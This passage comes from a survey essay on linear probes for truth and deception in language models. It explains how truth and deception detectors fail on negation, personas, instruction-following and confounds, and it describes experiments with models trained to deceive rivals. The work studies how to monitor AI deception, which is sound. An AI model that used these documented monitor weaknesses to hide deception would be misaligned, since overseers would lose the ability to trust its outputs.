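| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 3 |

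The vector misclassifies both negated statements. If the concept set includes all four kinds of statement, the polarity parts cancel and the difference of means points along t_G. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes the same calculation, in which adding the truth directions from ordinary and negated statements gives t_G and subtracting them gives t_P.

The remedy works well on simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a general truth direction for Qwen3-32B, fitted to statements about cities and Spanish words. The direction perfectly separated true statements from false ones, both with and without "not". On new statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, its median AUC was 0.96. At a false-positive rate of 1%, though, its median hit rate was only 50%, which would matter in a monitor that has to avoid false alarms.

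The two-direction account may describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed way of storing truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on ordinary statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes in layers 4 to 10 got negated statements almost exactly backwards, but those in the middle layers classified them correctly. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 10% for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. In the example, shrinking t_P to (0, 0.5) likewise makes the probe for ordinary statements classify "Paris is not in Japan" correctly, at 0.75.

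How well a probe transfers to new kinds of statements also depends on the language model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones from six topics. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They argue that Levinstein and Herrmann's results reflect a weakness of the language model, not of probing. This is plausible, but a probe can beat chance and still make many errors. The study also used only one layer per model, so some of the failures may come from the choice of layer.

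Comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training gives better evidence. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements ranked negated statements in the wrong order in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but in the right order after fine-tuning. The same concept set can therefore produce a vector that tracks whether names belong together in one version of a model and one that tracks truth more closely in a later version.

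### Searching for knowledge without labels

One response to bad labels is to use none. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). A researcher writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and rescales the two groups of activations to hide which word is present. A probe then gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises

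[p_yes − (1 − p_no)]² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this test perfectly. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every question, although the probe ignores the truth. A low loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other such property, so the result depends on which property is easiest to find.

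In their experiments, the methods often found the wrong distinction. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and looked for a vector in the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. PCA and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS from many of its random starting points. When they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

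A classifier trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the "Alice" vector may represent only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer, rather than the opinion itself.

Levinstein and Herrmann had found a similar failure with simple facts and their negations. In two of the three layers they tested, CCS probes gave sentences without "not" an average probability of being true of at least 0.97, and sentences with "not" at most 0.04. These probes were 50–57% accurate at telling true sentences from false ones.

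### What deception probes respond to

Researchers who want to monitor AI systems usually care more about deception than about false statements. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and put the same fact after both instructions. They trained a probe to tell the two cases apart, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't use the truth of the finished statement. It achieved AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as detecting when a model concealed insider trading.

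The result depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. These shares depend on how much the researchers varied each factor, but the result was similar on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

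With the standard instructions, the probes' average AUC over ten test sets was 0.689. The best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set after seeing the results gave an optimistic 0.797. A model told to be deceptive differs from one told to be honest in the role it plays as well as in any intent, so the training data can't establish Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect the intent to deceive.

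Other tests suggest that the role matters a lot. In *Position* (2026), probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often gave false positives on sarcasm, games in which the user asks for only wrong answers, and deceptive lines that the model only translated or recited.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the source of such errors. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them from an ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona prompt. In a second version, correct and false answers both followed the persona prompt.

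In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that every correct answer got a more truthful reading than every wrong one.

| Examples used to train the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
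|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, with and without "not" | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes all scored obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient right ones. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on true and false statements, plus questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, where the true answer was the disobedient one. The probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising after this training. Its result under the persona prompt is more impressive, because the training data contained no personas.

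### One vector with two possible names

These failures occur because the vector encodes whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the concept the user had in mind when labeling the set. If two properties separate the examples equally well, the examples can't determine which one the vector represents.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training it for the other. With rivals, the two labels are always opposites, so the probe's AUCs for them must add up to 1.

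In a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, a probe fitted to ally prompts had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rival prompts at the last layer, and therefore 0.994 for the false answer the model was trained to give. A probe fitted to both kinds of prompt had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth, so the truth was still readable, although a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might think the model had hidden it. The experiment shows no more than that, because the probe fitted to both had about twice as many examples and the true answer was written in the prompt.

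The same problem occurred in the vision study where only triangles could be red, and in the skin images where regular and irregular vessels shared their negative examples. In each case, the remedy is to add examples that have one property without the other.

Training probes on more varied examples often helps. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as logic or fiction, mostly worked on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also reports highly effective deception probes, using richer data and probes more flexible than a single direction.

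### Automatic discovery returns as sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find a model's concepts without a concept set. An SAE turns each activation into a longer list of strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up learned directions in those proportions. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) gives the usual training objective as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖h‖₁

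where x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, h is the list of strengths and ‖h‖₁ is their total size. The constant λ sets how strongly training favours a short explanation.

In the cat and happy example, the text's activation is (5, 3). With all directions scaled to length 1, the cat and happy directions rebuild it with strengths of 2 and 4.24, a total of 6.24. The two axes would need strengths of 5 and 3, a total of 8, so the penalty favours the real concepts. But a larger dictionary with room for a "happy cat" direction could rebuild the activation with a single strength of 5.83, which would make the penalty even lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports this tendency in real models, where larger SAEs may learn narrower, combined concepts as well as the ones that smaller SAEs missed.

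People therefore still choose the size of the dictionary, as well as the layer, the training texts and λ. They also choose a name for each direction, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Fong and Vedaldi had warned against judging image filters by the images that activate them most, because those are the easy cases.

ACE, the automatic method for images, also left people to name its clusters. SAEs aren't limited to image patches, but they can have 16,000 to a million directions, so researchers often have a language model name them.

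When the concept is known in advance, supervised vectors usually detect it better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do, as in AxBench. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher could choose from slightly reduced performance when balanced examples were plentiful. Some studies are more favourable to SAEs, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the baselines. In one case, SAEs that combined readings from many tokens seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when ordinary probes could combine them too.

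*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones. Classifiers that used five SAE directions were 87.4% accurate when the SAE was fully trained, 84.8% when its directions stayed close to their random starting values, and 77.9% when its directions were completely random. High accuracy on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. In Network Dissection, by contrast, random directions matched far fewer concepts than trained filters did. Supervised vectors are better for detecting a known concept, while SAEs are more useful for suggesting concepts nobody thought to test.

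### The eight criticisms compared

1. The vector depends on the examples. This recurred. Poulis and colleagues found that truth vectors for simple facts became almost perpendicular when they asked the model whether each statement was correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for different question sets. But a low cosine similarity can exaggerate the disagreement, because it counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues corrected for this, and the share of the variation in transfer between probes that similarity explained rose from 56% to 98%. The near-perpendicular vectors from two image collections may also have had more in common than they seemed to.

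2. The vector works only on inputs like its examples. This recurred, with negation as the clearest case. The position of a lie matters too. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), truth probes worked on short conversations that ended with a lie but poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

3. The vector picks up things that accompany the concept. This recurred, but the companions are now obedience, likelihood and role-play instead of grass or furniture.

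4. The model barely represents the concept. This changed form, because it now depends on the difficulty of the statement. Poulis and colleagues could read truth almost perfectly for single facts, but true and false statements were hard to separate when checking them took two or more arithmetic steps. A truth probe may therefore fail on the very claims that a user can't check.

5. An important concept is missing. This changed form, because a detector needs only one concept. What can be missing is a confounder that nobody tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests almost perfectly, yet its AUC under the shared persona prompts was only 0.171.

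6. The concept's reading carries other information. This mostly doesn't apply, because language models don't have to make their predictions from a short list of named concepts. A related problem is that users may mistake a probe's output for the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that CCS training rewards a probe for changing 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is.

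7. Meaningless concepts would do just as well. This recurred for methods without labels, as the "Banana" experiment shows. Supervised truth probes pass at least one such test. When Bao and colleagues replaced a Llama model's weights with random ones, the AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

8. The explanation doesn't help people. This changed form, because a deception probe is meant to raise an alarm, not to explain a decision. The corresponding test is whether it beats a monitor that simply reads the model's text, and *Telling FIBS* describes the results of such comparisons as mixed.

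Researchers in both fields fitted simple classifiers to small, chosen sets of examples, which is enough to explain why they met the same problems. The similarity is not evidence that critics of the vision work influenced the work on language models. Only some steering papers cite TCAV itself, and among the critics of truth probes, Farquhar and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues cite neither TCAV nor the studies that criticised it. Levinstein and Herrmann use an example from image recognition, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them, but it comes from research on ordinary classifiers.

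### What the vision critics did not foresee

TCAV's critics mostly studied readings and tiny steps, so they had little reason to examine large steps that take activations outside their normal range. When Ying and colleagues steered a model, the general truth direction made its answers slightly worse, while directions for particular kinds of truth improved them.

Free text is also harder to score than an image classifier's output. A classifier has a fixed score for each class, but a language model's answer may contain a true sentence, a false one and a joke. Researchers have to decide which tokens to read and who grades the result.

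Language models now also write many of the concept sets. Claude wrote the new instruction pairs for Natarajan and colleagues, and Gemini wrote most of the true and false statements for Ying and colleagues. If a model writes false statements in a slightly different style from true ones, a probe can learn the style. Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous statements by hand, but people may not notice a difference in style spread over thousands of sentences.

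The hardest new problem is that people disagree about what counts as an example. Almost anyone can sort striped pictures from plain ones, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be answering by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model treats as true, so its false answer is arguably honest.

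Published test sets conflict on this point. *Position* labels a "medieval peasant" persona's false statements as honest, but von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false statements as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. No probe could fully match both sets of labels, and collecting more examples wouldn't settle which is right.

### Where text has an advantage

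Examples that differ in only one respect are much easier to build in text than in images. Removing a dog from a street scene also changes the shadows, whereas Jayabahu's ally and rival prompts are identical except for one word. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth but keeps its topic, so researchers can easily build a test with known answers.

Researchers can also reverse an unwanted association, as von Klinski and colleagues did by using examples in which answering truthfully meant disobeying instructions. Reversing the association between cows and grass would require many pictures of cows in unusual places.

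However, near-identical pairs remove only the differences that their author has noticed. Von Klinski and colleagues tested one probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" and "no". The two texts differ by one word, but the resulting vector had an AUC of just 0.549 on the persona answers, even with their original prompts.
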